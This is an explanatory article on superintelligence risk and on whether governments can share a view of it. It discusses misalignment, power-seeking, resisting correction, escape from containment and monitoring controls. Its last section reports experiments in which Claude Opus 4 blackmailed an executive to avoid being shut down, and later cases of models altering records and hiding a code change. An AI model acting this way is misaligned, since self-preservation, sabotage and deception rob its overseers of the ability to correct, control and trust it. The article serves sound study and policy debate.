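# Superintelligence risk and whether governments can reach a shared understanding of it

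## What superintelligence is, and what it means for governments to share a view of it

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to planning a military campaign. Nobody has built it, but many leading AI companies intend to. Many researchers argue that people could lose control of such a system, and that this could lead to human extinction. Developers in more than one country are working towards it, so no government can remove the danger just by restraining its own companies. It therefore matters whether governments, above all those of the United States and China, see the same danger, and whether each knows that the other sees it. Even then, they might race to build superintelligence, because a government can believe it is dangerous and still have reason to pursue it.

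### Four definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good described superintelligence in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called the result an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

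The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the subject to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" improves on Good's definition, because some tasks have a ceiling (no machine can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, since perfect play ends in a draw) and a system with a trivial gap in its abilities would be hardly less alarming. But Good's comparison is clearer, because his machine has to beat the cleverest person in each field, whereas "the cognitive performance of humans" could refer to the best humans or typical ones.

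The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions hold. It defines superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Like Good's definition, this compares AI with all humans, and like Bostrom's, it allows for exceptions on some tasks, though "significantly" is a lower bar than "far" or "greatly".

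A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offered a different kind of definition. The paper contains a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. Its introduction uses the familiar definition of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but the treaty text defines artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

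Three of these definitions compare a machine with people, while the treaty definition depends on what the machine could do to them. A system with superhuman ability in virology and strategy but a poor grasp of contract law might therefore meet the treaty definition but not the Statement's. The narrower focus suits a treaty because it identifies what the parties want to prevent. But no inspector could ever apply the definition, because conclusively showing that an AI can destroy humanity would require it to do so.

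Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by having the parties presume that any developer who exceeds the draft's limits on AI development without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the draft then relies mostly on quantities an inspector can measure, such as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Governments would have to agree that it is worth stopping well short of superintelligence, but not on the exact point at which a machine becomes superintelligent.

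American legislators have tried to combine the two approaches. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. This list may cover more than the sponsors want. Scher and colleagues had already cited models that lied to their users in 2025, so the deception criterion, read strictly, might apply to products already on sale. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems.

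### Artificial general intelligence and the models of December 2026

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues set the bar slightly higher, at human level across all cognitive domains, and expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence. The gap between the two could be short, because an AGI able to do AI research could speed up the work that leads to superintelligence. This is Good's argument, but it starts from human-level AI rather than from a machine that already surpasses humans. Scher and colleagues' treaty therefore aims to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can do AI research.

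A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Their capabilities have risen quickly. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues described systems that solved hard exam questions and, according to some companies, wrote a substantial fraction of those companies' code. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. The best public models work as agents, which means that they carry a job through many steps without a person directing each one, and they often complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. A superintelligence would outperform the best people by a wide margin at nearly everything, and even the forecasters who expect it soonest place it in the future. It is harder to say whether today's best models count as AGI, and the answer depends a good deal on which tasks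 the definition includes.

### The American "Super Intelligence"

The vocabulary became less useful when President Donald Trump issued an executive order on 29 September 2026 telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies the change to correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. Statutes, existing regulations and contracts keep their old wording, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

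Trump's order told US agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" but kept the existing legal meaning. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, traced the order's definition to the US Code entry for artificial intelligence, which describes a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". This definition does not depend on how capable the system is, so it covers software that recommends films and would also cover a machine that could outthink every physicist alive. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reported that the order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition. That put the deadline at 28 November. The broad definition stands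 unless Congress enacts a narrower one.

Trump's stated reasons have little to do with danger. At the United Nations in September, he complained that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". In early December, he told reporters that the technology is "not artificial, it's super", then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark may have been a real worry or a joke, so it is weak evidence that he has a view about losing control of AI.

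Not everyone has adopted the new usage. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep writing "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for a model near or past "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly the older meaning. Giella found federal departments using both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

It is hard to tell what governments think from the term "Super Intelligence", because an American official who warns about its risks may mean chatbot fraud or the end of human control over the future. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had both agreed to use the term, and that their governments would hold a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits. The agreed subject was AI, but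 a reader who knew the word only from Bostrom would think it was machines that surpass humanity. American officials who do mean superintelligence in Bostrom's sense now have to describe it, for example as a system that its own makers cannot stop, even when those makers are American. Such descriptions are better evidence of what an official means than the term itself.

### What a government may mean by "AI risk"

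The term "AI risk" is no more precise. Governments use it to describe lost jobs, faked videos and biased hiring software, all of which can do serious harm without threatening civilisation. A catastrophic risk is a chance of mass death or lasting damage to civilisation, and it is existential if the outcome could be human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. At least four dangers can reach that scale, and they do not threaten the same people.

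**Loss of control** is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop an important AI system. The usual explanation is misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Scher and colleagues think human extinction could plausibly follow, either because the system removes people who might build a competitor to it, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that do not include human survival. The danger extends to everyone, including the country that builds the system. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly improves itself with nothing to limit it.

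**Misuse** occurs when an AI does what its user wants and the user wants to cause harm, such as by crippling a power grid or making a new pathogen. The attacker chooses the victims, although an epidemic would spread beyond the intended targets. Governments have a fairly strong common interest in stopping terrorists and criminals from misusing AI, but much less of one when the attacker works for a government.

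**Domination** is the danger that whoever controls the most capable AI gains lasting power over everybody else. If a rival state wins, every other country loses. If a small group wins, such as a company's leadership or a ruler equipped with mass surveillance, the citizens of the winning country also lose, and its elected government may too. Domination by a rival is an unusual danger for two governments to share, because each hopes for the outcome the other fears. According to Roll Call, President Trump told the United Nations, "Whoever wins SI, whoever wins superintelligence wins," and promised that the United States would stay ahead of China.

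**War over the technology** could start before anyone had built anything decisive. Nuclear peace rests partly on each side's confidence that it could strike back after an attack. Scher and colleagues list AI capabilities that undermine this deterrence as a possible trigger of war, because they give states a reason to strike first. A government that expected to lose its ability to retaliate next year might prefer to fight this year. War would endanger the people of the warring states and, if it went nuclear, a great many others. This could happen even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as leaders believe a rival is about to get it.

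Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive misuse, war or concentrated power, terrible as each might be, and they consider loss of control a greater and less reversible threat. One might reasonably question how much better a permanent dictatorship would be. Whichever danger is worse, a government's response depends on which one it fears. A government that fears loss of control has reason to slow down and to want its rivals to do the same, while one that fears domination by a rival has reason to speed up, which may leave less time for the precautions that keep an AI system under control. Two governments can therefore sincerely agree that advanced AI is the gravest danger of the age and respond with opposite policies.

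### Three grades of shared view

Even if governments had the same danger in mind, they could share a view of it in weaker or stronger ways. An old oak on the boundary between two gardens illustrates the difference.

Both neighbours sign a note to the residents' association saying that the tree "needs attention". One is thinking of leaves in the gutter, while the other thinks the trunk is rotten and will fall on both houses. They have **common wording**, which means they signed the same words, even if they understood them differently.

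Now suppose that each neighbour has examined the trunk and concluded that the tree will fall in the next big storm. Neither has mentioned it, and each assumes that the other is still worrying about leaves. This is **mutual belief**. Both are right about the tree, but this does them little good because neither proposes splitting the cost of felling it. Each expects the other to laugh or to suspect a scheme for getting more sunlight.

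Then a tree surgeon shows them both the rot while they stand side by side. Each now believes the tree is dangerous, knows that the other believes it, knows that the other knows this, and so on. This is called **common knowledge**, and it means neither can still pretend to the other that the concern is gutters.

Let *p* be the claim that superintelligence could escape human control, and let E(*p*) mean that every government in question believes *p*. Mutual belief requires only E(*p*). Common knowledge also requires E(E(*p*)), which means that every government believes that every government believes *p*, then E(E(E(*p*))), and so on without end. (Strictly, this is common belief, because knowledge would also require *p* to be true.) The second level matters in practice. If the United States believed *p* but thought that China did not, it could take a Chinese proposal for restraint as a trick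 to let China catch up. China could make the same mistake about an American proposal. Briefing each government privately establishes only the first level, but an event that both openly witness can establish many levels at once.

The Future of Life Institute says its Statement aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. A public list of signatures is a reasonable tool for that, because people who sign can see who else has signed and know that others can see their names. The list shows everyone, including governments, the extent of the opposition, but it doesn't show any government what another government believes.

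None of the three grades is an agreement to act. The neighbours who both watched the tree surgeon tap the hollow trunk may still argue over who pays, or each may wait for the other to call a contractor. Governments can also share a view of a risk and fail to act on it, and some say in advance how far they will go. Stan reported that Kratsios wrote of the new dialogue with China that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

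Governments can also act together without a shared view. Scher and colleagues point out that people who don't fear misalignment might still support a halt to AI development, because it would also reduce the risks of misuse, mass unemployment and international instability. A government that fears losing control of AI and one that fears only its rival's victory could accept the same limit on training, provided each could check that the other was complying.

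## The argument that superintelligence would be catastrophic

The case that superintelligence would end in catastrophe rests on six premises.

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. They have strong incentives to build it.
3. Its goals may not be the ones its makers intended.
4. Most goals give a system reason to gain power and to resist correction.
5. People could not stop such a system once it acted.
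6. The result would be permanent.

A system's "goal" here is whatever outcome its behaviour reliably steers towards, whether or not it has feelings. The argument needs all six premises, so refuting one is enough to defeat it. But few people on either side treat the premises as simply true or false, and someone who finds each one fairly likely would still assign some probability to catastrophe.

### Whether people can build it, and whether they would

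The human brain is unlikely to be the most intelligent system possible. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, and that the brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull. Computer chips run at around two billion cycles a second, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Machines already beat people at arithmetic and many games, so it would be surprising if human ability were the limit in everything else.

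The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this picture is confused. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that mice, people and machines can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, and that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, which humans gained through tools. A modern mining engineer has much the same brain as a Stone Age hunter but can remove a mountain. They think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and they expect AI alone to far outperform such people in only a few fields, such as chess, where speed matters most.

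This is a good objection to the ladder of species, but the first premise doesn't depend on the ladder. Carlsmith only requires a system that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or hacking. The system must also make plans based on a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would do for it. The chess example also counts against the objection, because Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a human in a human-machine chess team can hardly do better than defer to the machine. If more fields come to resemble chess, "people using AI" will mean people who approve whatever the AI recommends.

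Good's intelligence explosion is more doubtful, because each improvement to an AI may be harder to find than the last. Growth accelerates only if the gain in research ability outweighs the added difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much knowledge comes slowly, through experience in the real world. Self-driving cars took over two decades because each round of learning needed real roads, where mistakes can kill people. They expect AI to take over AI research gradually, with no single moment of take-off. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, likewise lists whether sufficiently powerful systems will be feasible by 2070 among the points a critic can dispute. But the six premises don't require an explosion, and Carlsmith deliberately puts little weight on one. A slower rise would mainly weaken the fifth premise, by giving people more time to notice and fix problems.

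The second premise is the easiest to accept. Carlsmith expected systems that plan to be useful for many jobs, and his main doubt was whether collections of narrow tools might do those jobs just as well. That doubt has shrunk since 2021, because companies now sell frontier models as agents. He also points out that people can have an incentive to build something dangerous without preferring the danger. A factory that can only make flammable tables has an incentive to make them if people will buy them. Rivalry between companies and between countries strengthens the incentive.

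Narayanan and Kapoor reply that badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Waymo, the most cautious of the four self-driving car developers they compare, is also the most successful, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind. This is decent evidence about failures that show up early, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. But a system that performed superbly until it had a great deal of power would give customers no earlier reason to reject it.

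### Whether its goals would be the intended ones

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is worth doing. According to his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only goal could be to make paperclips or, in an example from Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. Carlsmith gives the simpler example of a program that tries to lose at chess. Becoming more intelligent will not lead it to conclude that it should try to win.

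The orthogonality thesis is plausible but weaker than it sounds, because it concerns only what is possible in principle. Carlsmith, who credits the philosopher David Chalmers with the point, notes that intelligence and particular goals could still tend to go together in practice. Gallow observes that a system trained for some task is more likely to want to do that task than to have a goal picked at random from all conceivable ones. The thesis therefore removes one reason for confidence that things will go well, but it doesn't show that anything will go wrong. Showing that requires looking at how developers train AI.

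Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues, who work at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, summarise the reasoning. An automated process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers in a modern AI until its behaviour scores well, so engineers do not write its goals. Nobody can install a goal by editing those numbers or reliably read one from them.

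Training of this kind can go wrong in two ways, and Thorstad gives examples of both. Sometimes the score rewards something slightly different from what the developers want. One agent, scored on how few dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. In other cases the score rewards what the developers want, but the system learns to pursue something that only accompanied success in training. An agent trained to open chests with keys learned to pursue the keys, and when researchers put it somewhere with plenty of them, it collected keys and ignored the chests.

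Thorstad accepts that this happens but doubts that it scales to catastrophe. A system that values green tea slightly too highly is misaligned, but that is no reason to worry. Most of the vivid examples come from very simple agents, which cannot understand an instruction, let alone its spirit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

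Thorstad's test counts against the idea, found in the early literature, that a superintelligence would act like a literal-minded genie. It is weaker evidence against the argument from training, because a system could understand what people want and still have other plans, as a con man does. A stated refusal is also weak evidence because, as Thorstad acknowledges, a system that wanted to disempower people would be unlikely to say so.

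Still, Yudkowsky and Soares are more certain than their argument allows. Nobody can inspect a system's goals, so nobody can vouch for them. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that the goals would be lethal. The disagreement between experts depends more on this premise than on any other, and the experiments on current models discussed in the next section bear on it most directly.

### Whether most goals lead to power

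The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goal would still be dangerous even if the goal itself were harmless, like playing chess. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tendencies that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". His 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), gives the example of a chess robot. The robot can't play chess when it is switched off, so by its own measure it should avoid being switched off. More computing power would improve its chess, so it should acquire more. It would play less chess if its owners gave it another goal, so it should prevent them from doing that. It would treat any barriers they put up as problems to solve. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

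Bostrom generalised this in 2012 as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring more resources. He inferred that many intelligent agents would pursue these aims.

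Yann LeCun, a computer scientist and one of the best-known sceptics, objects that a machine will have no intrinsic desire to preserve itself unless people program one in. He may be right, but the chess robot would have a reason to stay switched on even without that desire, because it cannot play chess when it is off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) answers the charge that he is projecting human instincts onto machines by pointing out that the same reasoning applies to anything with a goal, including companies and committees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that some people might give an AI a survival goal on purpose. A few would welcome humanity's replacement, and others would like a more humanlike companion.

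A better objection is that useful things are not always worth pursuing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims that Bostrom's thesis tends to run together:

- Power would help most agents achieve their goals.
- Many agents would therefore pursue power.
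- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom's reasoning supports the first claim, but the argument for catastrophe needs something like the third. That requires showing that the agent would care very little about what happens to people. How much it would care again depends on how well training works.

Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He asks whether, given *n* options, there is one she would choose with a probability above 1/*n*. For any two options with different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each, so the existence of dangerous desires doesn't by itself show that Sia is likely to be dangerous. For example,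 if she wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, taking over the world first would delay her.

Gallow finds that Sia would tend to choose options that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, and give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. He concludes that the three biases may give reasons to worry, but lend at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

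Of these biases, the one toward protecting its own desires is still worrying, because it gives an agent a reason to resist correction. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. One reply is that an agent may foresee the change while it still has the old goal, and so have a reason to prevent it. Random desires are also an odd model of a commercial product, because developers train AI for long, complicated jobs in which money, access to computers and staying switched on are useful. Running a company for ten years is a better example of such a job than fetching milk. But developers can also train AI against seizing these things, and they have good reason to try.

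There have been attempts to settle the matter with a proof. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the power an agent has in a state *s*, such as standing in a particular room, as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step, and R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*. E averages over the rewards the agent might care about, and the fraction at the front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved that, in a precise sense, states that leave more options open have at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

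An agent that has been switched off has no options left. Suppose a patient agent must settle in one of 101 states, one of which is "off". If rewards are assigned to the states at random, "off" is the best place to settle only about 1% of the time, so most such agents would avoid being switched off.

Thorstad replies by replacing the "off" state with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that an agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. With 1,000 dream states and the same 100 others, the best state lies in Dreamland about 91% of the time. If agents really would go there, engineers have an easy way to retire them. If a clever agent would see that Dreamland is no better than being off, then counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result provides little evidence about real machines.

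The theorem is arguably too weak a basis for a treaty, and the claim that most goals lead to catastrophe remains unproved. But a capable system whose long-term goals conflict with people's wishes still has a reason to stop them from correcting it. The argument does not require most systems to be like this, because a single one could cause a catastrophe if it were powerful enough. Omohundro thought that designers could counteract the tendencies he described, and wrote in 2016 that he had seen no evidence that giving AI suitable goals was extremely hard.

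### Whether people could stop it and recover

Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI would work against the people trying to contain it, unlike the contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but does not act against the people cleaning it. The AI could run copies of itself on rented or stolen computers, make money, hire people, and take over automated factories or weapons. It might also behave well for years, until open defiance was likely to succeed.

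He does not think it would necessarily win. Smaller failures could come first, such as an AI stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure, and governments and companies would respond with recalls, laws or bans. Nuclear accidents helped shrink the nuclear industry in countries like the United States, and humanity has so far declined to clone people. For this to work with AI, the smaller failures have to be visible and survivable, and they have to come early enough for people to act before the serious ones. Very rapid progress would leave less time to do so.

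Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic, and their case is strongest here. In their account of how disaster would happen, AI systems first gain power as they become more capable, and that power then leads to loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that the first step can't be stopped, so they concentrate on making powerful systems well-intentioned. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop capable systems from getting power. Engineers already know how to give a program only the access it needs, make its actions reversible, and halt it automatically when it crosses a threshold. Simpler and more reliable AI systems can also monitor more capable ones.

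Narayanan and Kapoor also think that dangerous systems would reveal themselves early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it a factory. A system might fake good behaviour, but they regard deception as an engineering problem, and point out that defenders can examine the system's internals and use AI to help them.

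Relying on tests and controls has several problems. Tests weed out systems that misbehave during testing, but would miss any that misbehave only afterwards. Controls also add expense and delay. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a human who must approve every action either ends up approving actions without checking them or loses out to a less safe competitor, and their preferred controls might have a milder version of the same problem. They also exclude military AI, which is reasonable for an essay but leaves a large gap for governments, because a state at war may hand decisions to a machine sooner than any business would.

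The essay *AI is not normal technology* makes a different objection to their reasoning. It accepts that early impacts may well be gradual, but argues that later ones need not resemble those of electricity or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor are fairly open about this limit. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but not about computers, and they describe their forecast as the median outcome. A median forecast of slow, manageable change is compatible with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and an unlikely catastrophe can still justify precautions, which is why people insure their houses even though most never burn down.

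If people lost power to AI, they might not be able to regain it. A system with long-term goals would have no reason to give power back, and it would become harder to remove each year it stayed in control. Some philosophers deny that this would be a catastrophe, since humanity's artificial successors might be wiser and more numerous. Carlsmith takes the moral status of AI seriously and thinks that sharing power with it may one day be right, but he wants people to choose that deliberately. Almost any government would probably agree with him that people should make that choice.

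### Putting a number on the argument

Carlsmith assigned a probability to each step of his version of the argument, which concerns catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true. His steps differ slightly from the six above. He splits the problem of unintended goals and power-seeking into two questions: how hard it is to build safe systems, and whether unsafe ones do serious damage. He also treats permanence as part of humanity's defeat.

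| Claim about the period to 2070 | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
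| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying the six probabilities (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95) gives 0.0514, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that don't quite fit the claims.

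Because the result is a product, doubling any one figure doubles the total. Putting the third claim at 80% gives a total of 10.3%, and putting it at 10% gives 1.3%. A reader in December 2026, who can hire AI agents to do a programmer's work, might reasonably set the first two claims close to 100%. Setting both at 100% raises the total to 9.9%, even if the reader's view of how dangerous the systems are hasn't changed. Carlsmith's own low and high figures gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he revised his estimate to more than 10%, but he did not specify in his note which figures he had changed.

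Multiplying so many probabilities can bias the answer downwards. People are often reluctant to call anything more than 80% likely. Six claims at 80% give 26%, while three give 51%, so an author can shrink a risk just by splitting the story into more claims. People may also estimate the later claims without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. For example, in a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, humanity's defences have presumably already failed once. Catastrophe might also happen in a way the table doesn't include.

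A short list of steps can also mislead, because it can hide how many things must go wrong. Carlsmith tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because he already knew the result of his six-step version. He also says his figure might be too high, because specific stories about the future are usually wrong and because most of the people he talks to about AI are worried about it.

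Multiplying conditional probabilities is the correct way to combine them, so the weakness is in the inputs, which are one thoughtful person's judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor think such numbers are worthless for policy. Insurers can price car accidents because they have records of millions of them, and a poker player can calculate odds because the rules are known, but we have no such record or reliable model for AI catastrophe. They are right that nobody should treat 5% as a measurement. The table is more useful for locating disagreements. Two officials who arrive at 1% and 10% can compare their estimates row by row to see whether they disagree about the technology or about humanity's ability to respond.

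### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if no AI plots against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. Consumers can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and consumers have money because they too do useful work. Labour receives around 60% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Even cruel governments have needed workers and soldiers, which limited how badly they could treat people without collapsing.

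If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, that dependence ends. A company that insists on human oversight loses business to competitors that don't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which makes it harder to do without AI. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens, and AI may also give it new ways to influence what they think. People could try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from replacing them would spend money to shape policy and opinion in the opposite direction.

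Kulveit and colleagues describe a stage of relative disempowerment, which might at first look like success because people grow richer even as their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, and extinction could plausibly follow.

This route needs the first two premises of the original argument but not the fourth. It could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, since each owner might have good reasons to hand over a little more control. Technical work on alignment would therefore not be enough to prevent it. The paper offers some proposals but acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Carlsmith's 5% covers only scenarios with power-seeking AI, so any risk from this route would be additional.

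*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of democracy, but think these are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. Voters and governments will still hold power in the early stages, and could use it to spread ownership of AI or reserve certain decisions for humans. The pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe are familiar and plausible, but the step from losing influence to losing everything is much harder to establish, because it requires people to fail to defend themselves for decades while they still have the means.

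### What a policymaker has to accept

Precaution does not require certainty about any of this. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify halting the development of superintelligence, and note that regulators in the nuclear industry and elsewhere impose strict rules for risks hundreds of times less likely. If disempowerment killed everyone, cutting a 5% risk by a tenth would save 40 million lives in expectation. Cutting a one in 10,000 risk by a tenth would still save 80,000 in expectation.

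This calculation assumes that the measure helps, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. They oppose nonproliferation, meaning policies such as export controls and licences that keep powerful AI in few hands. They think it would concentrate power, leave the world relying on a few models with the same flaws, and deprive defenders of useful tools. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb many kinds of shock. Some of their proposals, such as protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and building up expertise in government, would help whoever turns out to be right. The value of others depends on who is right. Releasing powerful models openly, for example, might spread power among people but would make a superintelligence harder to control, as they acknowledge.

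A policymaker who accepts hardly any of the six premises can therefore support the measures that help in either case. They would need to accept slightly more to support requiring developers to test frontier models for dangerous behaviour and giving governments the ability to stop a project in an emergency. It is enough to think that superintelligence may be possible, that its makers may fail to control its goals, and that the damage might be irreversible.

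A halt needs much more justification, because it would be expensive and would delay real benefits. Its supporters need to think it reasonably likely that training will produce dangerous goals and that people could not contain the resulting AI. They also need to believe that other countries would stop too and that researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer. They do not need to believe that an intelligence explosion will happen, that most possible goals lead to conquest, or that superintelligence is only a few years away.

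Researchers can learn a good deal about goals and deception from weaker systems, so waiting for better evidence on those questions is sensible. Narayanan and Kapoor compare catastrophic misalignment to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, until further measurements settled the matter. Measuring the asteroid did not make an impact more likely, but the only conclusive test of whether people could stop a superintelligence is to build one and try, which would itself create the risk.

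## What present AI systems and expert forecasts show

A government that wants evidence about superintelligence has to rely on the behaviour of weaker systems, the speed at which they are improving, and the forecasts of people who study them. The behaviour of these systems is mostly evidence about whether training gives AI the goals its makers intended and whether AI would resist correction. The speed of improvement determines how long governments have to answer these questions.

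### Misconduct in experiments

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, ran the best-known experiment in 2025. Its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a job in a simulated company and a reason to misbehave, such as the prospect of being replaced or a conflict between its assigned goals. In one run, the model learned from internal emails that it was going to be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reported blackmail attempts and other misconduct in as many as 96% of tested scenarios. Models from other companies behaved similarly and often disobeyed explicit instructions.

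The 96% is a maximum, and researchers designed the scenarios to provoke bad behavior, so it doesn't show how often an AI assistant would blackmail a real employer. But nobody had programmed a survival instinct into the model, so the result is some evidence against Yann LeCun's view that machines won't try to preserve themselves unless people build that in.

Anthropic offers a less alarming explanation. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and said it had removed the behaviour from newer models. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model was imitating a villain from its training text or had worked out that it could not finish its job once somebody switched it off. Better text may permanently prevent imitation, but if the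 model reasoned its way to the behaviour, the problem could return in more capable models because the reasoning would still be correct. In later case studies, from summer 2026, Anthropic described models altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. These show other forms of misconduct, but not how common it is.

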